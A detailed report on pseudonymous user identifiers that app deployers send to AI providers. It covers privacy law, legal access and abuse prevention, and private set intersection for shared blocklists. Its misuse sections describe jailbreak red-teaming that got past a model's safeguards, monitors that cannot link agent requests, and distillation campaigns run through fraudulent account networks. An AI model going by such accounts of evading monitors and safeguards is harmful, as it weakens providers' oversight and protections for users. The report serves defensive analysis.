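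The Board has also commented on search queries, which resemble AI requests. EU competition rules require Google to share search data with rival search engines after anonymising the people who searched. Talus (2026), the Board's chair, pointed out in a letter to the European Commission that this anonymisation protects only the person searching. The GDPR still applies to personal data about others in the queries. Similarly, if a student asks an AI how to help a named friend with an eating disorder, the request contains the friend's health data even if the student is identified only by a pseudonym.

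Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the Board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for this search data, even though it considered the click data highly unique. Talus warned that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances, so AI providers may not be able to rely on the same approach, even if they too promise by contract not to identify anyone.

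### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission tried to change the definition of personal data by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the amended GDPR would have said that data that could be used to identify someone is not necessarily personal.

Business groups wanted lighter duties where the risk of re-identification is small. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, replied that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Talus also opposed it and, MLex reported, told a conference in March 2026 that people's dignity and autonomy need protection even when companies process pseudonymised data.

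Member states sided with the regulators. Their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026, would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has a position. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the EPP, its largest group. The existing definition therefore still applies.

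The Commission's version would probably have helped AI providers that receive random codes and impersonal questions, because they could have said more confidently that they hold no personal data. It would have helped much less where providers receive plain hashes of email addresses, because they can identify many users from those hashes by themselves.

### A plain hash, a keyed hash and a random code

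The table shows the likely result for the homework app under the Court's reasoning.

| Identifier | For the app | For the provider, looking only at the identifier | For the provider, with the text of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of an email address | Personal data | Almost certainly personal data | Almost certainly personal data |
| Keyed hash | Personal data | Probably not, if the provider can't get the key or the name | Personal data if the text and other available information identify the student |
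| Random code | Personal data while the app keeps the table | Probably not, if the provider can't get the table or the name | Personal data if the text and other available information identify the student |

A plain hash fails because guesses take little computation to test. The Court referred to identification that the law prohibits, so a provider's own policy against testing guesses is not enough, especially since the provider can change that policy at any time.

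A keyed hash and a random code have much the same legal status for the provider. They differ more when a student leaves, because the app can delete a random code from its table but can still recreate a keyed hash. Once the code is deleted, the conversations the provider still holds could become anonymous, but only if nobody is reasonably likely to recognise the student from the text.

In practice, whether a log counts as personal data usually depends on the text in it. The provider can't easily tell which files identify their authors, so the safest course is to treat the whole log as personal data.

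### Is a plain hash even pseudonymous?

Acar and colleagues argue that hashing an email address without a key doesn't meet the GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation. The definition requires a company to keep the information needed to reverse the hash "separately" and to guard it. The company can't do this, because reversing the hash takes only a list of addresses or a program that guesses plausible ones, and anyone can get these. If the company encrypted the addresses instead and protected the key, the result could qualify.

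There is a reasonable case that hashing counts as pseudonymisation. If a company keeps its customer list away from the analysts who use the hashed data, controls the software they run and forbids them to test guesses, the analysts may be unable to attribute the data to anyone. European authorities have also treated hashing as a form of pseudonymisation. ENISA ranks it as a weak technique, and the Spanish regulator and the EDPS used the word "pseudonymisation" in the title of their joint paper on hashing.

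That defence works better inside one company than between a deployer and an AI provider, because the homework app can't control which lists of addresses or what software the provider has. Acar and colleagues seem right about this case, and the Board's draft guidelines also give an unkeyed hash of a name as an example of failure.

A plain hash is probably personal data for the provider whichever side is right. But the GDPR recognises pseudonymisation as a security measure and takes it into account in several other duties. If a plain hash doesn't qualify as pseudonymisation, the app's operator can't count it as such towards those duties.

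### The FTC and California

The FTC often starts instead by asking whether a company's claims match its conduct. In their 2024 statement, FTC staff warned companies not to claim or act as if hashing made personal information anonymous. They added that the opacity of an identifier "cannot be an excuse for improper use or disclosure".

The cited cases concern rather different conduct. Nomi tracked shoppers by their hashed device numbers. The hashing didn't excuse the tracking, but the charges Nomi settled alleged that it had misled people about how to opt out.

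The fertility app Premom had promised to share only "non-identifiable data". In 2023 the FTC alleged that it shared users' advertising and device identifiers with other companies, which could use them to infer who a user was and connect that person to the app. In a January 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that InMarket had used a device identifier to track people over time and across apps without their informed consent. The FTC objected to persistent identifiers in both cases even though they weren't described as hashes, so replacing a hash with a random code wouldn't necessarily address its concerns.

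A homework app that tells students it shares "only anonymous data" with its AI provider would be taking a risk. It could more safely say that it sends their questions with a code that lets the provider recognise repeat users and block abuse. None of these cases involved an identifier a company used only to stop misuse, and the staff's reference to "improper use" suggests a proper use is possible.

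The 2024 statement comes from staff and isn't a rule. The Commission's leadership changed in January 2025, so the statement may not show which cases the Commission would bring now. But the ban on deceptive business practices that the statement relies on is federal law regardless of who runs the agency.

In *Explaining de-identification*, Rijo (2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, as California's Consumer Privacy Act illustrates. Information is "deidentified" under the Act only if nobody can reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and hold recipients to the same rules by contract. The Act defines pseudonymisation in almost the same words as the GDPR.

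The Act also lists a "unique pseudonym" among the identifiers that can be used to recognise a consumer over time and across services. A plain hash that two apps send for the same student fits this description closely. A random code that only the homework app uses fits it less well, but may still be personal information because the app can link it to the student. The Act applies only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, so it may not cover a small app.

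### What the app owes its users

The Banco Popular case most clearly affects privacy notices. The Court held that the SRB had to tell people about likely recipients when it collected their comments, whether or not the comments would be personal data in Deloitte's hands. People need this information to decide whether to hand over their data.

The GDPR contains a corresponding duty, and using a random code doesn't remove it. The homework app should therefore tell students at sign-up, in words a 15-year-old can follow, that it sends their questions to an AI provider. If the app uses a gateway that may send questions to either OpenAI or Anthropic, its notice should cover the gateway and both providers, at least by category.

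A deployer that wrongly treats these identifiers as non-personal data may face only a mild penalty. The EDPS first reprimanded the SRB, then reconsidered and imposed no sanction because of the measures the SRB had taken to protect people. Good pseudonymisation can therefore help a deployer even when the data still counts as personal data.

The app also needs a suitable contract with the provider. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process data, from a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. A provider that answers a student's algebra question acts for the app. If it also decides for itself what to scan for, whom to block and how long to keep the results, it looks more like a controller for that work, with its own duties to the student.

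A contract could bar the provider from reversing identifiers, comparing them with its own customers' addresses or asking the app for names. These terms would make identification less likely, but they would have to allow exceptions for emergencies and legal orders.

### When the student asks the provider for their data

If the student asks the provider for a copy of their homework questions, the provider may not know which records to send. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* reports that people keep their rights to access pseudonymised data unless the controller shows that it can't identify them. The GDPR doesn't require a controller to collect extra information just to answer such a request, so a provider that has avoided learning students' names doesn't have to start asking for them.

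The Court reasoned similarly in the Banco Popular case. It said that if an organisation has no way to identify people, the law can't impose duties on it that depend on identifying them.

These requests are easiest to answer when the app sends plain hashes, the weakest identifier, because the provider can hash the email address in the student's letter and search for the result. It can't do that with a keyed hash or random code, so the student needs the app's help.

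The friend whose eating disorder the student described has no code and may not know that the conversation exists. The provider could search its logs for the friend's name, but it might find many people with the same name and have no way to tell them apart.

### Who can demand the name

If a court can order the deployer to look up a user, investigators don't need to reverse the code. They can start with a suspicious conversation, ask the provider for the code and the deployer's name, and then ask the deployer who the user is. They can also start with a person's name, get that person's code from the deployer, and then ask the provider for the conversations.

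In the US, investigators can generally get basic account details with a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. They generally need a warrant from a judge to get the contents of stored messages. Parties to a lawsuit can also subpoena relevant business records.

Prompts can lead investigators to a person, as in a criminal case that Forbes reported in October 2025. A suspected administrator of child abuse websites told an undercover US agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts, which were harmless in themselves. Investigators then obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to provide information about the user who had entered them. OpenAI held the account details because this was a consumer account. If the suspect had used a deployer's product, OpenAI might have had only a pseudonymous identifier, and investigators would have had to approach the deployer as well.

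If the homework app deletes a student's table entry under its normal policy, it can't hand that entry over in response to a later order. But a court can order a company to stop deleting records. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI's obligation to keep saving new logs ended that September.

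During those months, OpenAI's usual 30-day limit didn't reliably protect the users of a deployer's product, who had no part in the dispute and probably never heard about it. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. Those conversations came from consumer accounts, but the text in API logs could also identify someone even after names are removed.

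Providers may also go to the police without an order. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles signs of planned violence in ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff review it in context. The most serious cases are investigated further. If OpenAI finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies law enforcement. It says its criteria are flexible because someone planning an attack may not mention the target, method and time in a conversation.

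That judgement can be difficult even when the provider has an account to examine. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for content about violence and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so. The user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

OpenAI's statement is about ChatGPT and doesn't explain what the company does about end users who reach its models through a deployer. If OpenAI found a credible threat under the student's code, it could give the police the conversation and the name of the homework app. The police would then have to find someone at the app, possibly in the middle of the night, who could look up the student.

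## Do user identifiers help stop misuse?

User identifiers probably help a provider stop a persistent abuser without cutting off a product's other users, if the deployer is honest and runs the product well. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published figures showing how often this happens. Identifiers help much less when the deployer is careless, and hardly at all when the deployer is the abuser.

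### The trail an attacker leaves

The main argument for identifiers, which needs little evidence, is that they let a provider act against one abusive user without affecting the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model with strong hacking abilities, repeats this argument.

Identifiers can also help a provider notice abuse. Finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, usually takes many tries, and the failed ones can alert the provider. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had testers recruited through the security firm Gray Swan try to extract help with biological weapons. They made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good reports of success, about one per 100 attempts. The safeguards blocked the testers about once every four messages.

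In another of OpenAI's tests, 19 people with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours on the same task and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained information practically useful for making a weapon, and that its monitor would have caught all three.

An identifier would tie failed attempts like these to one person. Without one, each could pass for a stray request from a curious 15-year-old.

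OpenAI's own safety case relies on being able to trace repeated misuse to one user. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's protections. OpenAI said it was fixing the flaw and that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. This safeguard works only if OpenAI can link the flags to one person. If the attacker worked through a deployer that sent no identifiers, OpenAI could link the flags only to the deployer.

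OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. These systems work only if OpenAI can tell which conversations belong together.

OpenAI has had a similar problem with a different monitor, which watches for AI agents that exceed their instructions. Some API requests contain nothing that links them to earlier ones. The monitor can still check each of these requests, but it can't reconstruct the whole sequence or automatically pause it.

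Linking a user's requests has probably become more useful as models have improved. With GPT-5, OpenAI saw a low risk of someone assembling dangerous biological knowledge from harmless-looking answers, because novices in its tests gained little. A year later, in its threat model for GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI warned that a user could combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". A stable identifier links a user's sessions within one app, but often not their activity across accounts or products.

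A provider that recognises a user can also take milder measures than blocking them. For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of hacking questions and gives its monitors more context to examine. If OpenAI applied these measures to a single identifier, a student flagged by mistake might hardly notice.

### No count of blocked identifiers

Evidence that identifiers help stop misuse would include figures on how many identifiers a provider has blocked, how often the people behind them came back, and how many of the blocks were mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have published any of these figures. OpenAI says it has measures to stop banned people from returning through other accounts, but doesn't say how often they try or succeed.

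OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no figures for safety identifiers. It does show that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and made 126,597 child-safety reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the services covered by its European moderation statistics. The list includes ChatGPT and the video generator Sora but not the API, which deployers use to reach OpenAI's models.

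The closest published numbers are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The number of bans was almost eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic had reported for the previous six months.

These bans apply to Anthropic's own account holders, and many may be unrelated to dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other reasons for a ban, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. A rise in bans could therefore result from more misuse, better detection or a campaign against fake sign-ups.

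Overturned bans make up 0.4% of all bans but 11% of appeals. The true share of mistaken bans probably lies between the two figures, because some innocent people don't appeal and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to.

Even these figures would leave out a student whom Anthropic blocked by mistake in the homework app. People have to log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, and the student has no Anthropic account. The mistake would not appear in the counts of bans or appeals.

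Without naming anyone, a provider could test whether identifiers help stop misuse. For example, it could compare harmful traffic from the same deployers before and after they started sending identifiers, and check how much of it resumed under new identifiers after each block.

### When the deployer is careless

A provider can't make identifiers work by itself, because deployers decide whether to send them and what to put in them. OpenAI acknowledges that its blocks also depend on the deployer keeping blocked users from opening new accounts. If the homework app lets anyone sign up with an unverified email address, a blocked student can return with a new identifier in a few minutes.

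Visitors who haven't logged in are even harder to block, because a block on a session ID may last only as long as the visit. Requiring a credit card or ID, as OpenAI suggests, would help, but a homework app can hardly expect 15-year-olds to provide either.

Some careless mistakes would harm innocent users. Suppose the developer copies OpenAI's sample code into the live app and forgets to replace the sample identifier, "user_123456". Every student's question then arrives under that identifier, and OpenAI sees a single, extremely busy user. If OpenAI blocks that user, all 50,000 students lose access, and the app is no better off than if it had sent no identifier.

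Deployers have a reason to take care, because they can lose their own access. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a 2026 appeal posted on OpenAI's forum, a developer in the UK describes losing an account used to run several consumer apps. The developer suspected the cause was something end users did, possibly from countries where OpenAI doesn't offer its services. The appeal gives only the developer's side, and the real cause may have been different, but it shows the kind of loss that identifiers are meant to prevent.

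### When the deployer is the abuser

If the deployer itself is misusing the model, its identifiers are worthless as evidence because it can make them up. OpenAI says it uses automated and manual checks to distinguish an abusive deployer from an honest one with an abusive customer. It also looks for signs that a deployer is trying to get around its biological and chemical safeguards. It doesn't publish those signs, but they presumably include things that are harder to invent than a user identifier, such as how the deployer pays and where its requests come from.

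The best public example of such an investigation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one, which AI companies often do with their own models. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with the model.

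| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata, clues in the technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

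Anthropic says it also used matching IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services. It says it identified each accused company with "high confidence". It didn't publish the data, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports each accusation.

The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a business customer. The requests could also look harmless. One example prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious of such prompts because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of them tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

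The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Such a reseller is like a deployer, since it passes on other people's requests. Accurate end-user identifiers would have helped Anthropic separate the distillers from the reseller's other customers, but the reseller had no reason to supply them.

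Anthropic doesn't credit end-user identifiers with exposing any of the three campaigns. Its identifier field is part of a request's metadata, so some of the accounts may have filled it in and revealed something. But the signals Anthropic describes in any detail are about payment, timing and infrastructure. A provider facing a large, organised operation would probably do better to study these than to rely on identifiers the operation supplies.

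Those signals also identify people. While looking for the organisations behind the accounts, Anthropic identified individual researchers and senior managers. Few people will object to this when the targets have apparently broken the rules on an industrial scale, but a provider also holds IP addresses and payment details for its honest customers and could use them in the same way.

The homework app's students are better protected from this kind of tracing, because the provider sees the app's IP address and payment card rather than theirs. So these signals wouldn't help the provider find one abusive student among the app's 50,000. To do that, it would need an identifier, help from the app, or clues in the text.

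A provider can trace a campaign without stopping it. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The Hacker News reports that Google had also disrupted attempts, involving more than 100,000 prompts, to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models.

### What 100 flagged answers contain

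An identifier links a person's flags as well as their requests, so its value depends on how accurate the flags are. On OpenAI's difficult test cases, 64.7% of the flags from GPT-5's biology monitor were correct, and the monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous answers.

If the monitor flagged 100 answers from that test, about 65 would be dangerous and 35 would not. It would also have missed 12 or 13 other dangerous answers.

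The test cases included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between more and less risky biology. Ordinary traffic has fewer of these, which reduces false alarms. But dangerous answers are also much rarer in ordinary traffic, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags even when the false alarm rate is low.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 84% of those but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Out of a million answers, it would flag 84 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 8% of its flags would be correct. These rates are invented, and the real precision could be higher or lower than 65%.

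Neither figure is the share of bans that are mistaken. A flag on one answer may only delay or withhold that answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company considers a violation's severity and any earlier violations before acting. For suspected work on biological weapons, it uses automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in the field.

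Several flags on one person are weaker evidence of misuse when the same cause could explain all the mistakes. If each flag had a 35% chance of being wrong and the mistakes were unrelated, three flags would all be wrong only about 4% of the time. But a microbiology student may set off the same false alarm every week by asking about the same legitimate coursework. Without an identifier, the student would get a few interrupted answers, but with one, the provider would see a pattern of suspicious behaviour that only a careful reviewer might recognise as coursework.

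OpenAI has since become stricter about hacking. It said the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users, and let people using ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked request on a weaker model. A deployer's users may not have that option unless the deployer builds it.

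Some people also say that OpenAI punished them by mistake. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a forum thread, the developer sergeykomlev describes using Codex to build a tool for exporting a company's own account records. About a day later, OpenAI sent a warning for "Cyber Abuse". The developer appealed unsuccessfully and never learned which request had caused the warning.

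This claim is unverified, but OpenAI's systems have made some mistakes. In another thread on the forum, *Account Deactivated*, a reply to rvarella acknowledged a "known issue" that had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but didn't say how many. Both developers could at least complain to OpenAI directly, which a student who uses OpenAI's models through a deployer can't do.

### Asking for a name instead

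A pseudonymous code can show that the same person has returned, but not whether a request to find a weakness in a hospital's software comes from the hospital's security engineer or a criminal. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for such requests. For its more sensitive abilities, it has turned to an approach in which users give up their pseudonymity.

OpenAI calls Trusted Access for Cyber "an identity-gated access pathway". Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Approval covers only a particular person or service, for a particular project, model and product. Before sending any requests to GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also list the IP addresses they will use.

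A user's level of access can greatly change which requests a model completes. Security engineers sometimes need a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that someone could attack a flaw. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for these exploits with its usual safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a level of trusted access for defenders. Trusted access still has limits, so under Daybreak Blue the model fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of arbitrary hacking tasks.

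OpenAI has a similar biology programme for organisations. OpenAI vets each organisation and its intended use of the model, and continues to monitor its requests. The monitoring matters because a verified user can still misuse the model, and someone else can steal their account. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

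People can also lie to pass the checks. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its sign-up routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three.

The effects of an identity check depend on whom the provider checks. Checking the company behind the homework app makes it harder for an abusive deployer to get started and doesn't require any student's name. Checking the students would make it harder for a blocked student to return, but it would also link their names to every question they asked. The counselling app's clients could find that reason enough not to use the app.

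A provider can limit this loss of privacy by asking for names only from people who want to use its models' most dangerous abilities. A student who needs help with quadratic equations can then remain pseudonymous, but a security researcher who needs a working exploit gives up more privacy, because the provider's records will link their name to detailed knowledge of how to break into someone's software.

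## Can companies find a shared abuser without showing each other their users?

Two companies can find a shared abuser without showing each other their users if that person gave both companies the same email address or another matching detail. Published methods need little computing power, and large companies already use them to check passwords and measure advertising. They are harder to use against abusers, because being on a list of suspected abusers can harm someone and no calculation can show whether the list is right.

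The separation that protects honest users also makes a shared abuser hard to find. Suppose the homework app blocks a student who keeps asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the student then signs up for the counselling app. With random codes or separate keys, the counselling app gets no warning about the student, and the homework app has no record of where the student went.

### What a common code would cost

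If both apps used a plain hash or shared a secret key, the provider would immediately recognise the blocked student, along with everyone else who uses both apps. If 5,000 people use both and the homework app has blocked five of them, the provider could connect the homework and counselling records of all 5,000.

A more careful version would keep the everyday codes separate. The homework app would send the counselling app only the hashed addresses of people it had blocked, and the counselling app would compare them with its own users' addresses. The other 4,995 people would be unaffected. But a dictionary attack recovers most hashed addresses, so the counselling app could identify blocked people who had never used it. A shared key wouldn't prevent this, because the counselling app would need the key to make the comparison and could then use it to test guesses.

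### Two lists and two secret exponents

Private set intersection is a protocol that lets two parties learn which entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. One long-established form uses the same mathematics as the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which browsers and websites use to agree on a secret over an open connection. Meta's *Private matching for compute* explains the idea with two people who want to compare email lists and use encryption that gives the same result whichever of their two keys they apply first.

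If the counselling app wants to know which of its users the homework app has blocked, the steps are:

1. The apps agree on a hash function that turns an address into a number, and on a very large prime number, p. After each calculation they keep only the remainder from dividing by p.
2. Each app picks a secret exponent. Call the homework app's a and the counselling app's b.
3. The homework app hashes each blocked address to get a number h, raises h to the power a and sends the result. The counselling app raises what it receives to the power b.
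4. The counselling app hashes its own users' addresses, raises each number to the power b and sends the results. The homework app raises them to the power a and returns them in the same order.
5. The counselling app looks for numbers that appear in both sets.

An address on both lists ends up as the same number, because the order of the exponents makes no difference:

(hᵃ)ᵇ = hᵃᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

This toy version uses p = 23, which is far too small to be secure. The homework app's exponent is 3 and the counselling app's is 7. The counselling app has two clients. One is the blocked student, whose address hashes to 4, and the other is someone whose address hashes to 9.

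| | Blocked student | Other client |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the address | 4 | 9 |
| After the counselling app applies its exponent, 7 | 8 | 4 |
| After the homework app also applies its exponent, 3 | 6 | 18 |

Meanwhile, the homework app works from its own list. It raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, and the remainder after dividing by 23 is 18. The counselling app raises that 18 to the power 7 and gets 6. This matches the student's 6 in the last row but not the other client's 18, so the counselling app knows which client the homework app has blocked. (Some numbers turn up twice by coincidence, since there are only 22 to go round.)

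With numbers this small, the counselling app could also work out the homework app's secret. It has the hash of the student's address, 4, and the number the homework app sent, 18, so it can try successive powers of 4 until it reaches 18 on the third attempt. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues) describes Google's version, which replaces remainders with points on an elliptic curve and has about 10⁷⁷ possible exponents.

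At the end, the counselling app learns which of its users are on the homework app's list and how long that list is. The homework app learns how many users the counselling app checked, but not who they are or whether any of them matched. If the homework app shuffles the numbers before returning them, the counselling app learns only how many of its users match, not which ones.

### A keyed hash of an address nobody else sees

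Comparing lists in pairs gets unwieldy, because 1,000 deployers would form 499,500 pairs. One organisation could instead keep a common list and protect it with a keyed hash. But each deployer would then need either the key or the organisation's help to check the list. With the key, a deployer could guess addresses and test whether they were on the list. Without it, the deployer would have to send its users' addresses to the organisation.

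An oblivious pseudorandom function removes that choice. It lets someone compute a keyed hash with help from the key holder, who neither sees the input nor reveals the key.

Using the same toy numbers, suppose the organisation's key is 3 and the counselling app wants to check the student's address, which hashes to 4. The app masks the 4 with its own exponent, 7, and sends the result, 8. The organisation applies its key and returns 6. The app then removes its mask by raising 6 to the power 8, which in this small system undoes raising a number to the power 7, and gets a remainder of 18. The organisation would also have got 18 by applying its key directly to the 4, but it saw only the 8. The app can now look for 18 on the coded list.

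The key holder has to take part in every guess, so it can count and limit them. If it allowed each deployer 100,000 checks a day, a deployer would need about 156 years to try all 5.7 billion addresses in Have I Been Pwned, compared with about seven seconds with a plain hash.

The apps would have to keep these codes to themselves. If they sent them to the AI provider as end-user identifiers, each person would have the same code in every app, and the provider could again link each person's activity across apps.

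### Leaked passwords and shop sales

Google's Password Checkup, a Chrome extension, warned people who logged in with a leaked username and password. Its designers ruled out looking people up by a SHA-256 hash of their username because that would have given each person a "unique, stable identifier" that a dictionary attack might reverse (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019, *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*).

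The browser runs the username and password together through the slow hash function Argon2. It masks the hash and sends it to Google, along with the first two bytes of the unmasked hash. Google applies its key to the masked hash and returns the result with every coded entry filed under those two bytes. The browser then removes its mask and checks for a match among the entries. Google never learns whether there was one.

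The two bytes reveal a little, but the researchers estimated that at least 357,000 other username-and-password pairs share them. Keeping that number so high is expensive because each lookup must download every leaked entry filed under the same two bytes, about 51,000 on average. Hiding one more bit would nearly double both the running cost and the network delay.

The list held 3.36 billion entries after Google cleaned it. In four weeks of early 2019, 667,716 people installed the extension, which checked 21 million logins and found leaked details in 1.5% of them. The median check took 8.5 seconds, but users could keep browsing while it ran. Every 1,000 checks cost about $0.19, so checking each of the homework app's 50,000 students once would cost $9.50 at that price. A list of people blocked for misusing AI would also be much shorter than Google's list.

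Google's other well-documented system, Private Join and Compute, measures whether advertising works. The company that showed an advertisement knows who saw it, and the shop knows who bought something. Through the protocol, they learn how many people did both and how much those people spent in total, but not who they were.

On a typical day, each pair of companies ran the protocol about 1,000 times, with around 100,000 entries on each side. According to Ion and colleagues, one run cost 0.084 US cents, three-quarters of it for sending data. If 1,000 deployers all compared lists of that size with one another, the 499,500 runs would cost about $420 in total. Negotiating an agreement for each pair would presumably cost more.

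The counselling app can't learn which client to watch from a protocol that reveals only totals. But two AI companies could use it to count the blocked users they have in common, which would show how often abusers move from one to the other. A very small total might expose an individual user. The notes on the published code for Google's *Private Join and Compute* suggest stopping if the overlap is below a threshold, or adding random noise to the result.

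Meta also uses private set intersection to check business users' new passwords against leaked ones (Meta, 2023). Messenger's warnings about harmful links rely on an oblivious pseudorandom function, according to PPC Land's *Meta's Messenger gets a cryptographic shield nobody asked about but everyone needed*.

### Guessing who is on the list

Private matching hides the entries that don't match, but it doesn't stop anyone from entering names they have no legitimate reason to check. Messaging apps had this problem with contact discovery, which finds the people in a new user's address book who already use the service.

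*All the Numbers are US*, a 2021 study of WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram by Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, noted that private set intersection could do this matching securely but was still too slow for services with billions of users. WhatsApp uploaded people's contacts to its servers. Signal hashed the phone numbers first, but this helped little because the researchers could reverse such hashes in an average of 57 milliseconds each.

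Hagen and colleagues also showed that an outsider could query one number after another. Within a few weeks and with modest equipment, they checked 10% of all US mobile numbers on WhatsApp and 100% on Signal. Better cryptography wouldn't have prevented this. They point out that a service can't fully rule out such enumeration, because honest users need to look up their contacts.

A shared list of AI abusers would have the same weakness. A dishonest deployer could enter the addresses of people who had never been its users and see which ones matched. The exposure would also be more serious, because many people don't mind others knowing they use WhatsApp, but few would want an employer to learn that a company had blocked them over a question about pathogens.

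Only the company whose user list is more sensitive should see the matches. If the homework app's company saw them, it would learn which people on its blocked list were having counselling. It could then add anyone else to the list to find out whether they were too.

Several published measures make guessing harder:

- *Rate limits* cap the number of lookups. After the study, Signal reduced the number it allowed and WhatsApp got better at detecting large-scale attacks, according to TU Darmstadt's *How WhatsApp, Signal & Co Threaten Privacy*. Hagen and colleagues also designed a scheme in which an app mostly checks for recent changes instead of repeating its whole search. They calculated that Signal could then make its limits 31.6 times stricter if 0.1% of its user database changed each day.
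- *Slow hashing* makes each guess expensive. Password Checkup requires 256 megabytes of memory and, on an ordinary processor, about 0.7 seconds per guess.
- *Signed inputs* restrict what a company can enter. In some published versions of private set intersection, each entry needs a signature from a trusted third party. An email service could sign an address only when its owner asked to join the counselling app, so the app couldn't check strangers. The email service might then learn who was seeking counselling.

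Rate limits and slow hashing make it harder to recover the whole list, but they do little to stop someone from looking up a particular person. An employer with access to the system needs only one lookup to check a job applicant.

The formal privacy guarantees of both Google protocols also hold only if participants follow the steps correctly. Google warns that a company that deviates from Private Join and Compute could learn which people matched. It recommends checking beforehand whether either side has a reason to cheat, and suggests code audits as a further safeguard.

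### False lists and innocent matches

A match shows only that the same address is on both lists, not that it belongs on either. Google says its protocol doesn't check whether companies enter real data, so a deployer could list a rival's customers as abusers. An honest list can also be wrong. If the homework app doesn't verify email addresses, a bully could sign up with a classmate's address, ask about pathogens and get the address blocked. The counselling app might then turn away the classmate, who had never used the homework app.

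Innocent behaviour can also look suspicious when several companies combine what they know. *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts* (2019) proposes a way for websites to work together to spot thieves who try one person's stolen passwords on site after site. People who forget which password goes with which site do much the same thing, so the system has to distinguish forgetful users from thieves.

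Requiring several companies to list the same user before revealing a match would filter out some mistakes. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a protocol that lets organisations compare lists of suspicious network addresses and reveals an address only if it appears on at least a chosen number of them. If AI deployers set that number at three, a single false entry would reveal nothing on its own. But a deployer could still enter guesses and learn which of them were on at least two other lists, since its own entry would count towards the three.

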